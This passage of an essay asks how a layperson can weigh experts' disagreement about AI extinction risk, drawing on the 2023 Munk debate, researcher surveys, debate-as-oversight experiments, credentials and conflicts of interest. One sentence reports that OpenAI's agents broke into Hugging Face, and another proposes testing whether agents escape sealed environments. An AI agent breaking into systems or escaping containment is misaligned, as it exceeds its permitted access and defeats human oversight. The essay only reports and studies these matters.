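A layperson can see from the tally of rebuttals that a speaker replied, but usually not whether the reply was any good, and Goldman asks only for an "ostensible" rebuttal. A speaker may also have more replies because he has debated the subject more often, and the speaker who does know more may still be wrong about this question. The tally will seldom be as one-sided as in Goldman's example, because professional scientists usually manage some rebuttals.

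Goldman calls the proper use of this evidence "a very delicate matter", mainly because polish is easy to mistake for knowledge. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who discusses the same problem as one of demeanour. Brewer thinks demeanour is an especially bad guide where people pay high prices for it, as they did in ancient Greece, when the Sophists taught rhetoric for money, and as they do now in courts where each side hires its own witnesses. A juror who sees a calm, fluent expert may learn only that one side could afford to hire one.

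Levy extends the worry about polish to the replies themselves. Citing Guerrero, he argues that convincing rebuttals show familiarity with the issues and rhetorical skill, both of which an industry's paid advocate can acquire. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts "every single time" unless the experts are also skilled debaters. On his view, laypeople can use a tally of rebuttals to spot someone who barely knows the subject, but not to tell a scientist from a skilled paid advocate.

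That objection is strongest when a real expert faces a hired one. When both are real experts, one may still debate better for reasons unrelated to who is right. The tally is therefore a noisy sign, but it doesn't necessarily favor the expert who is wrong.

### The Munk Debate

Bengio and LeCun debated AI risk on 22 June 2023 at a sold-out event in Toronto held by the Munk Debates, a Canadian series. The resolution was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. According to the organizer's *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Bengio and Max Tegmark of MIT argued for the resolution, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it. Each speaker gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal, followed by about forty minutes of open discussion and then closing statements.

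At the start of the debate, 67% of the audience voted for the resolution and 33% against, and 92% said they were prepared to change their minds. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that the voting system broke down for the closing vote and the organisers collected votes by email afterwards, from an unknown number of people. A commenter on the post who had been in the hall said the voting page would not load, and advised against giving the final vote much weight.

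The published results differ as well. The recording of the debate ends at 61% to 39%, a six-point shift to the sceptics, but the organisers, Munk Debates, later posted 64% to 36%. A commenter who copied down those figures at the time saw the sceptics' gain given as 4%, presumably because of rounding, and Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* also gives 4%. The organisers' page, *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), now lists a three-point swing and a win for the sceptics. Three or four points is the best available figure, and it could easily be noise because the number of emails behind it is unknown.

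Even an accurate count would not show which side argued better, because a majority has more people to lose, as Robert Wiblin pointed out in a comment on von Wendt's post. If 10% of each camp had changed sides in Toronto, the sceptics would have gained 6.7 of every hundred listeners and lost 3.3. Support for the resolution would have fallen from 67% to 63.6%, which rounds to the official 64%, although the two teams had been equally persuasive. Munk Debates (2023) was wrong to announce that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, because three points is the net change, and in Wiblin's example 10% of listeners switch.

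The resolution was also vague. According to *Munk Debate on AI*, a 2025 post that collects remarks from the event, Tegmark said his side was arguing only that the risk "is not zero percent", while LeCun called it negligible. A listener who thought extinction 5% likely and one who thought it 60% likely could both have voted yes.

### What each side left unanswered

A listener keeping the tally in Toronto would have found gaps in both columns.

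LeCun argued that engineers would make AI safe step by step, building a system about as smart as a mouse and checking that it behaved before building a smarter one. Bengio replied that if LeCun was proposing solutions, he must accept "that there is a problem that needs to be fixed". LeCun could agree with this reply, decisive as it sounds, and still hold his main claim that the engineers would succeed. In the same way, a pharmacist who locks up her morphine can admit that theft is a problem and still think it very unlikely in her shop.

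LeCun's argument also had a gap, because his method protects people only if every developer follows it. By von Wendt's account, he relied on nobody being stupid enough to build a dangerous system without knowing how to control it. A sceptic about AI doom, commenting on the same post, thought LeCun had made a good case overall but might have misled the audience a little by not saying that his plan was speculative.

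Mitchell argued that a machine smarter than people in every respect would understand what they meant. If asked to fix the climate, it would know that they did not want to die in the process. People who warn about AI risk usually answer that such a machine might understand people perfectly and not care. One commenter complained that Bengio and Tegmark missed their chance to say this. But Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, describes a speaker arguing later that more intelligence would not make an AI care about people, just as more intelligence would not have improved Hitler. A listener who did not connect the two remarks, made many minutes apart, would think Mitchell's point went unanswered, so even counting replies takes some understanding of the subject.

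Tegmark repeatedly asked the sceptics how probable a catastrophe was. LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping people out, and Tegmark put the asteroid risk at one in a hundred million. Mitchell thought the risk from AI was very low but gave no figure. She also argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as disinformation, which may be true but doesn't bear on whether the threat exists. However, in MLST's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, Tim Scarfe and David Foster complain that Tegmark gave no credible mechanism by which AI would drive humanity extinct. The warning side did describe routes to disaster, including malicious users and machines that outcompete people, but it is easier to name such routes than to show in detail how they would happen.

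People who knew the subject judged the arguments differently. Von Wendt, who fears AI and calls himself heavily biased, thought Bengio and Tegmark had far stronger arguments and was surprised that the vote moved against them. One of his readers thought the sceptics had made the best points and that Tegmark had attacked straw men. People's criticisms of their own side are probably more informative. The doom sceptic who liked LeCun's case said that Mitchell "wasn't good at responding" to the others' arguments, and named Bengio as the best debater of the four. The pharmacist can look for such remarks without judging the arguments herself.

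Goldman's method also assumes one expert on each side, but the sceptics in Toronto disagreed with each other. LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future, though important elements were missing, and his reassurance depended on engineers controlling it. Mitchell thought it was not possible in that time, and her reassurance depended on its not arriving. Counting their replies together would credit the team with two answers that partly contradict each other.

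### How an hour of argument moves an audience

The Harvard event of 11 March 2026, where the audience's mean estimate started at 50.5%, had more reliable voting. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case in his and Yudkowsky's book. He then took questions for about 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and for another 13 from the audience. About 180 people came, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 who completed a survey both before and after.

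Their mean estimate rose to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and the other 54 stayed in the same band. Those who had heard least about the subject changed their estimates most.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
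| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups began with similar estimates, so the gap between them opened during the event. Newcomers may have moved because they were hearing for the first time good arguments that the others had already taken into account, or because they didn't yet know the objections. The table fits both explanations. The fall among the experts amounts to only two people out of ten. Newcomers' confidence in their own estimates also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, though an hour is little time to study a subject.

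Kestin moderated the talk, Soares gave it, and they wrote the study together. The polling was anonymous, so this needn't have distorted the answers, but they also chose the questions. For one question, they told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the estimates. They acknowledge other limits besides the self-selected audience. People may have felt social pressure to report more worry afterwards, and they heard only one speaker, with one view. No comparison group answered the survey twice without hearing the talk.

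Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the shift. The ratio compares a real tendency to move upward with an even chance of moving either way, and does not measure whether the audience moved towards the truth. Kestin raised objections, including whether systems trained on human writing might be easier to align with human values, but nobody on stage had the task of defeating Soares. He could show that he had answers, but the pharmacist would not have seen an opponent such as LeCun test them.

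Small polls suggest that an argument's effect on people depends on whether they also see replies to it. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports polls of about 570 members of the American public. AI Impacts asked them how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed each of them one argument, and asked again. In the first poll, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them, often while saying that they found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts suspected that the counterarguments listed under each argument were responsible, and removed them. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% then raised their estimates, 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3%.

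By Goldman's test, the people in the first poll reacted sensibly. They saw a case and replies to it, but no answer to those replies, so the sceptical side looked dialectically superior. That superiority came from the layout of the page, and AI Impacts could have reversed it by printing one more round of answers. A debate organiser who decides which side speaks last has a similar but weaker influence.

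One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which warned that AI might contribute substantially to making music. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates but third from the top for being compelling. The argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates, perhaps because it mentioned a figure of 5%, lower than what many people had already answered. The numbers are rough, since AI Impacts calls the survey casual and did no careful error checking, and the first poll was tiny. Still, people who find a point about music more compelling than most of the real arguments are not reliably telling good reasons from irrelevant ones.

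### Experiments where the truth is known

Nobody knows the truth about AI risk, so these votes can't show whether debate leads people towards it. Researchers looking for ways to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do have tested debate on questions with known answers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had two people who had read a long text debate a question about it before a judge who had not. One argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and both could show the judge short quotations. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for an answer that was right only half the time.

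Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges who had not read the text were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without help. If a debate about AI were that informative, it would move the pharmacist from even odds to 88%, a likelihood ratio of about 7. Judges also became more accurate when both debaters became more persuasive, because the added skill helped the one defending the truth more. This counts against the strongest version of Levy's objection.

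Not every experiment found that debate helps. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, showed people written arguments for a right and a wrong answer, followed by a round of counterarguments. People did about as well without the arguments. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker language models judge debates between stronger ones. The judges did better with debate than without help when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked. Results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the judges had the same information as the debaters but needed the skill to use it.

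In the reading experiments, a quotation turns an esoteric claim into an exoteric one because the judge can see the words, and a debater defending a falsehood eventually runs out of passages to quote. Hinton and LeCun have no such text for their disagreement about AI risk, because the events they disagree about haven't happened. The pharmacist mostly lacks the skill to judge what present evidence implies about much more powerful machines, so her position is closer to that of the judges on the mathematics tasks.

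The debaters in these experiments also differ from the laureates in what they know, because one of them is defending a false answer and has the text that refutes it. An expert who is sincerely mistaken doesn't have that disadvantage, and may give fluent, honest replies that no opponent can yet refute.

Judges' earlier opinions also affect how much a debate helps them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge disputed factual claims, including claims about Covid-19, after hearing either two AI advisers on opposite sides or a single adviser. Debate produced more accurate judgements overall. On Covid-19, people with mainstream beliefs improved by about 15 points and sceptics by about 5, although the sceptics had more to correct. AI risk has no settled answer that would show which listeners need correcting.

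### What would settle the matter

A better test would have real experts from both camps debate questions about AI that nobody can answer yet but whose answers will be known within a year or two, such as whether agents will break out of a specified kind of sealed environment. The organisers would randomly assign laypeople to watch the debate, read a written statement from each side, or see only the result of an expert survey. Each layperson would give a probability before and after, and the organisers would score these once the outcomes were known.

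The AI Impacts polls are a reason to choose the last speaker by lot. To test Levy's objection, coached advocates with second-hand knowledge would replace the experts in some debates without the audience knowing. People from each camp would separately mark which points had received a reply. This would show whether the camps can agree on a tally, and whether the speaker with the better tally turns out to be right more often than chance.

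If the better tally picked the right side 60% of the time, the organisers would need about 200 debates on separate questions to distinguish this reliably from coin-tossing, and more viewers per debate would not reduce that number. If 60% were the true figure, the pharmacist's one recording from Toronto would help her only slightly. A good result would also apply directly only to claims that events can settle within two years, so she would still have to decide whether someone who argues well about next year's AI agents is a better guide to the risk of extinction.

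## What numbers, credentials, prizes and citations show

A debate involves only a few people, so the pharmacist might prefer to know how many experts are on each side. Goldman lists agreement from other experts as useful evidence, but he thinks laypeople can easily give it too much weight. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru announced that AI would destroy humanity, a thousand followers would agree, but they would also have agreed if he had announced the opposite. Someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing about AI from the followers. Likewise, a fourth person who repeats a rumour adds no evidence if all four heard it from the same neighbour.

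### How much each extra expert adds

Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and all three say that a certain claim about AI is true. Each would say this 70% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false, so one expert's word has a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or about 2.3. The ratios multiply to about 12.7 if the three reached their views independently, but the combined ratio is still 2.3 if two of them copied the first. The table shows how confident a layperson who started with even odds should become.

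| Who says the claim is true | Likelihood ratio | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 2.3 | 70% |
| Three independent experts | 12.7 | 93% |
| One expert and two who always copy him | 2.3 | 70% |
| One expert and two who copy him half the time and otherwise judge for themselves | 4.0 | 80% |

Goldman proves the general rule behind these figures. A second expert's agreement multiplies the odds that the first expert is right by the chance that he agrees when she is right, divided by the chance that he agrees when she is wrong. A blind follower agrees 100% of the time in both cases, so his agreement leaves the odds unchanged. The same is true of someone who agrees 40% of the time whether she is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

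Experts can talk to one another and still be independent enough for their agreement to count as evidence. If Bengio read Hinton's reasons, looked for objections that Hinton had missed, and agreed only after answering them, his agreement would add evidence because he might have caught a mistake.

A small group of experts can outweigh a larger one if its members are more independent. Two independent experts of the kind in the table have a combined ratio of about 5.4, while five opponents who all copy one leader have only that leader's ratio of 2.3. A layperson should therefore be 70% confident that the pair is right. Goldman says he wouldn't advise a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that laypeople could assume experts are independent until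 they learn otherwise. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same third person.

### Whether followers can be good judges

Goldman's proof holds the leader's reliability fixed, but a layperson is usually unsure how reliable the leader is. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that this makes the proof's main assumption illegitimate, and he gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese survey of the debate, explain his argument with the example of a weather forecaster. People who believe whatever the forecaster says may know nothing about the weather, but sensible people will have picked him because his forecasts were good, which makes them good judges of meteorologists.

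Suppose the pharmacist thinks a stranger is equally likely to be a real expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right 50% of the time. She should be 70% confident in what he says. She then meets two people who chose him separately and now believe everything he tells them. If such people follow 80% of the real experts they meet and 20% of the guessers, the stranger is probably a real expert, and her confidence should rise to 88%, even though neither follower has ever thought about the question itself. But if both picked him because of the same prize, their choices count only once, and her confidence should rise to only 82%.

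Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive for climate change. Scientists in other fields understand scientific method, so they can recognise competent climate researchers even if they take the conclusions on trust. Coady still sees some truth in Goldman's warning, drawing on economists' work on information cascades, in which people set aside what they know and follow whoever chose before them.

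People's opinions can also lack independence when nobody has copied anyone. In *Belief Dependence*, Zach Barnett imagines that millions of people tell the sex of a chicken by its strut, while a woman named Dawn goes by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time. When Dawn calls a chicken female and the millions call it male, an outsider should think the two answers about equally likely, because the millions all use the same method. Barnett's rule is that an opinion adds no evidence if an outsider could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already heard.

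The pharmacist should therefore ask why experts agree, as well as whether they have talked to each other. A thousand researchers who fear AI because of one argument about goals and power are like the millions with the strut, and so are a thousand who dismiss the danger because the systems they work with keep breaking.

### Signatures and surveys

The best-known list of people worried about AI risk is the signatories to the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to the New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*.

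That number can't be turned into a percentage, because nobody knows how many people read the sentence and declined to sign. Those who disagreed had no opposing sentence to endorse. The wording is also as vague about probability as the resolution in the Toronto debate. Some prominent signatories, such as the congressman Ted Lieu and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, aren't AI researchers.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists notable signatories by achievement, and the categories overlap. Bengio appears as a Turing Award winner, an author of the standard textbook on deep learning, and one of the two most cited computer scientists. Hinton appears twice, so adding up the categories counts these two people five times.

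The worried experts also work together. Hinton, Bengio, Andrew Barto, Eric Horvitz and Dawn Song all signed the 2023 statement and are among the 22 authors of Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Seven of the 22 had also written a 2024 article together in *Science* on extreme AI risks. Co-authors are hardly blind followers, since they can object to each other's drafts, but the statement, the article and the paper come from overlapping groups.

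Sceptics can cite surveys of researchers too. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of the researchers in their 2023 survey how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 54.7% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". In the same survey, 57.8% of participants gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, so the first result doesn't show that most researchers dismiss the warnings. Both results can be right if researchers think the public worries about the wrong things.

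A survey like this one is better evidence than a petition because we know how many people were asked. Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading venues. They kept the invitation vague so that it wouldn't attract only people with strong views, and they got replies from 15% of the 18,459 working addresses.

Even so, 2,778 replies are much weaker evidence than 2,778 independent judgements. Grace and colleagues note that the average of many rough guesses can be fairly accurate, but averaging doesn't cancel out errors that respondents share. In a related study they cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked the question. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

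Shared errors make a group's average less precise. By a standard formula, if the errors of n people have a correlation of r with one another, their average is as precise as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. For the 1,321 researchers who answered the main extinction question, a correlation of only 0.1 would reduce the effective number to about ten. Nobody has measured the correlation, because the right answer isn't known yet.

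### What degrees and posts certify

If counting experts doesn't settle much, the pharmacist could look at who the experts are. She will mostly see proxies, outward signs of expertise such as degrees, prizes and citation counts. A degree is worth only as much as the methods it shows someone has learned. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt, even though their profession values credentials highly. Machine learning's methods clearly work for building systems, but a doctorate in the field doesn't show that someone can forecast what much stronger systems will do to the world.

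In Anderson's hierarchy of expertise, as Levy summarises it, a doctorate outranks a master's degree, an active researcher outranks someone who only has a doctorate, and a winner of major grants and awards outranks both. The hierarchy helps when everyone agrees which field a question belongs to. On neural networks, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all rank at the top. If the relevant field is the control of advanced AI, Bengio probably ranks above LeCun, and people with far fewer honours may outrank both. But choosing that field biases the result towards worry, because someone who thinks the danger negligible is unlikely to spend a career studying it.

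Job titles have similar limits. A professorship shows that other academics valued someone's research, and running an AI company shows that a person can raise money and ship products. Levy points out that people trying to cast doubt on climate science found an ally in Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. He says both sides in long-running disputes usually have excellent credentials.

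### What prizes certify

The 2018 Turing Award honoured work on deep learning that had already succeeded. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that two of the three winners, Hinton and Bengio, signed the 2023 statement and that LeCun did not. If each laureate were right about AI risk 70% of the time and all three judged independently, this split would justify 70% confidence in the majority, or 55% if each were right only 55% of the time. If Hinton and Bengio had influenced each other so completely that their opinions counted as one, the split would justify no preference.

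LeCun joined Hinton's research group after his doctorate, and Bengio later worked with LeCun at Bell Labs on a system that read handwritten cheques. LeCun's dissent at least shows that he doesn't simply follow Hinton.

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum post about these careers, gives a reason to think that the prize does reflect some foresight. The three men backed neural networks when most researchers preferred symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules, and they persisted through a barren period from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. That was a judgment about the future of AI, and it proved correct. But the post argues that they were drawn to neural networks because of the resemblance to the brain, which is probably not why the networks work so well, and that they failed to foresee how fast AI would advance in the years before 2023. It concludes that their views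 on AI risk deserve more weight than most people's, but less than leading experts' views deserve on most other subjects.

That assessment seems fair, but the successful bet doesn't help the pharmacist choose among the three men, because they all made it. A good score in forecasting tournaments would be more direct evidence of foresight, at least about the near future.

For anyone who already knew about Hinton's Turing Award, his 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics is little further reason to trust him on AI risk. The Nobel committee was judging work that went back to the 1980s. He had signed the extinction statement the year before, and the prize did not strengthen his reasons for fearing AI.

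### What citations certify

The Center for AI Safety's press release describes Hinton and Bengio as the two most cited computer scientists, and Song as the most cited scholar in computer security and privacy. Levy accepts that citation counts are a good rough guide to how highly other researchers regard someone, but he worries that a group may shut out dissenters. Scientists cite the people their community takes seriously and ignore those it regards as cranks, and dissenters seldom get into prominent journals. Mainstream researchers will say the dissenters' work isn't good enough, the dissenters will blame gatekeeping, and an outsider can't easily tell who is right.

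Either camp in the AI risk debate could complain that citation counts are unfair. Safety researchers might cite mostly one another, and the rest of the field might ignore them whatever the quality of their work. But even a fair count wouldn't show who is right about the risk. Hinton co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the present AI boom. A researcher who cites that paper is using its method, not judging whether Hinton is right about extinction.

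Surveys have compared worried and unworried researchers by workplace more often than by citations or seniority. In Grace and colleagues' survey, academics and people in industry gave similar estimates of the chance of extremely bad outcomes. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) does report a divide, among 25 leading researchers interviewed in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than staff at the leading companies that it would lead to explosive growth. Company staff may know more because they see systems first, or they may have more faith in what they are building. Interviews with only 25 people can't show which.

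### Whether knowing about AI safety counts as a credential

Familiarity with AI safety research might be a better proxy than any prize, because that research is about the disputed question. In the 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

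Many respondents knew little about safety research. Some 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, or knew only the name. This is the idea that intelligent systems will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Respondents familiar with safety concepts also tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

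Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research. If so, the pharmacist should give less weight to eminent researchers who have never studied the problem. Field quotes Yampolskiy's comparison with software, where being a developer doesn't make someone a cybersecurity expert.

Another possibility is that worried people choose to study safety, which is hard to rule out because of how Field recruited participants. Most of the safety researchers came through a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety that also funded the survey. They made up about 9% of respondents, or roughly ten people. Only about one in ten of those invited took part, and people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

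The relationship is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The most worried participants knew slightly less than others about machine learning, so a sceptic could argue instead that worry comes from ignorance of how real systems work.

Field also ran a small experiment in which participants read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were about dangerous technologies, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. If learning the arguments makes experts worry, the first three should have raised concern more than the fourth. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but Field found no statistically significant difference between the passages. This counts a little against the first reading, although reading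 an excerpt for five minutes is very different from studying a field.

Other surveys show the same pattern but don't explain it. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave a median probability of 9% for extremely bad outcomes, compared with 5% for those who had thought less. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), about 40% of students agreed with the wording of the extinction statement, and those who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree. Most students probably take such a class for reasons other than fear of extinction, so this result fits the first reading somewhat better. But students who choose the class may already expect AI to become very powerful.

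By contrast, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that newcomers and well-read listeners in a Harvard audience gave similar estimates before the event. The audience's median was about ten times that of the researchers. Whatever draws people to a talk on extinction seems to matter much more to their estimates than reading does.

Both readings are probably partly true. To find out how much each one explains, someone would have to offer a full AI safety course to a random half of a group of machine learning students and compare the two halves a year later. Until then, the pharmacist can reasonably give slightly more weight to experts who have studied the safety arguments, whichever side they end up on. The opinion of an expert who read the arguments closely and remained unconvinced would be especially informative, because prior worry can't explain that expert's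 interest in them.

### What a credential can rule out

Credentials are more useful for ruling people out than for deciding which expert to trust. The pharmacist can use Grundmann's test to dismiss a pundit, and Anderson's check on the Oregon Petition would work just as well on a petition about AI.

She can also reject some claims about the experts themselves. Hinton and Bengio understand AI and still fear it, so it isn't true that people fear AI only because they don't understand it. Nor is it true that no informed person could be calm about it, because LeCun is.

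The range of qualified opinion is evidence too. Grace and colleagues infer from it that there is no strong evidence, understood by all experts, that such catastrophes are either certain or implausible. This doesn't prove that Yampolskiy's 99.9% and LeCun's figure of under 0.01% are wrong. But each man has to claim to have seen something decisive that hundreds of competent researchers have missed, and a layperson may fairly ask what it is. A legislator can dismiss a witness who testifies that all serious scientists are worried, or that none are, without knowing which laureate is right.

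## How to discount interests when every side has them

The pharmacist already allows for interests when a drug company's sales representative praises a new tablet. Goldman defends a narrow version of this habit. If a layperson has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and no other basis for choosing, she may trust the second expert more. He values this test because laypeople can often find out what an expert stands to gain, even when they can't follow the expert's reasoning. But he concedes that both experts often have interests that could bias them, and then the test helps only if one clearly has more at stake.

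Levy, citing Guerrero, doubts that laypeople can judge how much to discount each side for its interests. People who dismiss climate sceptics for taking oil money soon hear the sceptics say that climate scientists need grants. Levy thinks this charge has some merit, though he doesn't think the two sides are equally compromised. Many scientists' salaries depend on their next grant, and scientists want prestige. The usual reply is that anyone who overturned the consensus would win enormous rewards. Levy answers that doing so would take years of work and the help of other laboratories, and that the same pressures would make the time and help hard to get.

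Dissenting is easier in AI than in climate science, since LeCun can publish his doubts without anyone's help. But the interests in AI are larger and harder to separate.

### What each group stands to gain

Almost every group in the dispute could profit from alarm, and almost every group could also profit from calm.

| Group | What alarm could bring | What calm could bring |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders and staff | Products that look powerful, and rules that small rivals can't afford to follow | Fewer restrictions and a higher share price |
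| Safety researchers and nonprofits | Donations, jobs and standing | Good relations with the companies, and richer donors |
| Academic critics of the warnings | Press interest in their rebuttals | Attention and money for the problems they study |
| Sceptics with companies or investments | Customers and staff who leave a rival | Freedom to build, and confident investors |

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, reached a market value of about $1.76 trillion on its first day of trading in November, and that its prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) lists the motives that cynics see behind such warnings. They think companies may want to make their products look powerful, distract people from present harms, or persuade governments that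 only a few large firms can be trusted with AI.

Safety nonprofits depend on donors. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. So a safety nonprofit may raise money by warning about AI companies, and raise more if those companies prosper.

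Experts can also have interests that come from their own careers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. He co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, and the organisation will have more work if people share his worry.

Academic critics compete with safety researchers for attention. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam says that vague talk of extinction draws attention away from more urgent problems. Margaret Mitchell, who works on AI ethics at Hugging Face, objects that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Both may be right, but if people worried less about extinction, they would probably give more attention to problems like these.

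LeCun worked for Meta for twelve years and then founded a start-up, AMI Labs, to build the kind of system he thinks must replace today's chatbots. Strict limits on AI development would hurt AMI Labs and also Extropic, a maker of AI hardware run by Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

Experts can have interests other than money. Guerrero (2021), in *The interested expert problem and the epistemology of juries*, uses "interested experts" to mean people who know a subject but also have values and preferences about it. That includes almost everyone in this dispute, even people who joined the field because they were frightened.

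### What a statement is worth once interest is counted

Suppose the pharmacist wants to know whether the people who run an AI company really fear their own technology. They might issue a public warning 95% of the time if they fear it and 85% of the time if they don't, because a warning also makes the product look powerful. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 85, or about 1.1. If she began with even odds, a warning should raise her confidence that the fear is real to 53%.

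Suppose someone makes an admission that hurts their own interests. If people make such an admission 30% of the time when they believe it and 5% of the time when they don't, sincere people make it six times as often. A layperson who was 50% confident that the speaker believed it should become 86% confident. The admission is strong evidence because people rarely make it insincerely, even though most who believe it keep quiet.

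The sentence about existential risk in Anthropic's prospectus is fairly weak evidence of what the founders believe. Companies that sell shares list every danger they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the lawyers might have asked for the sentence even if the founders didn't believe it.

These ratios are about sincerity, and a sincere expert can be wrong. Suppose an informed researcher has a 60% chance of coming to fear AI if the danger is real and a 40% chance if it isn't. The table shows how one researcher's warning would then change a 5% estimate of AI risk.

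| What the pharmacist hears | Likelihood ratio for the speaker's sincerity | Likelihood ratio for the danger | Her estimate of AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning that helps the speaker | 1.1 | 1.02 | 5.1% |
| A warning that costs the speaker | 6 | 1.33 | 6.6% |
| A warning from someone she knows to be sincere | No limit | 1.5 | 7.3% |

Even if the researcher is perfectly sincere, the layperson's estimate moves only to 7.3%, because she has just one person's honest opinion. To move it further, she needs a reason to think the researcher judges such dangers well.

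A statement can also go against the speaker's interest without being evidence about AI risk. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) profiles Andrew Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who holds $700,000 of equity and says the AI laboratories are badly overvalued. He would lose money if buyers believed him, so he probably means it, but a company can be overpriced whether or not its product is dangerous.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

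On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that his colleagues there and at OpenAI sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), sceptics had seen the companies' warnings as an attempt to make their products seem all-powerful.

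Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left after four months, two months before he would have owned any Anthropic shares. Someone who wanted to profit from Anthropic's valuation would have waited. The sacrifice isn't perfect proof of his sincerity, since he still holds shares in OpenAI, may have had other reasons to leave, and became famous overnight. But he also accused OpenAI, which is unlikely to raise the value of those shares. A ratio of 6 seems fair for his sincerity.

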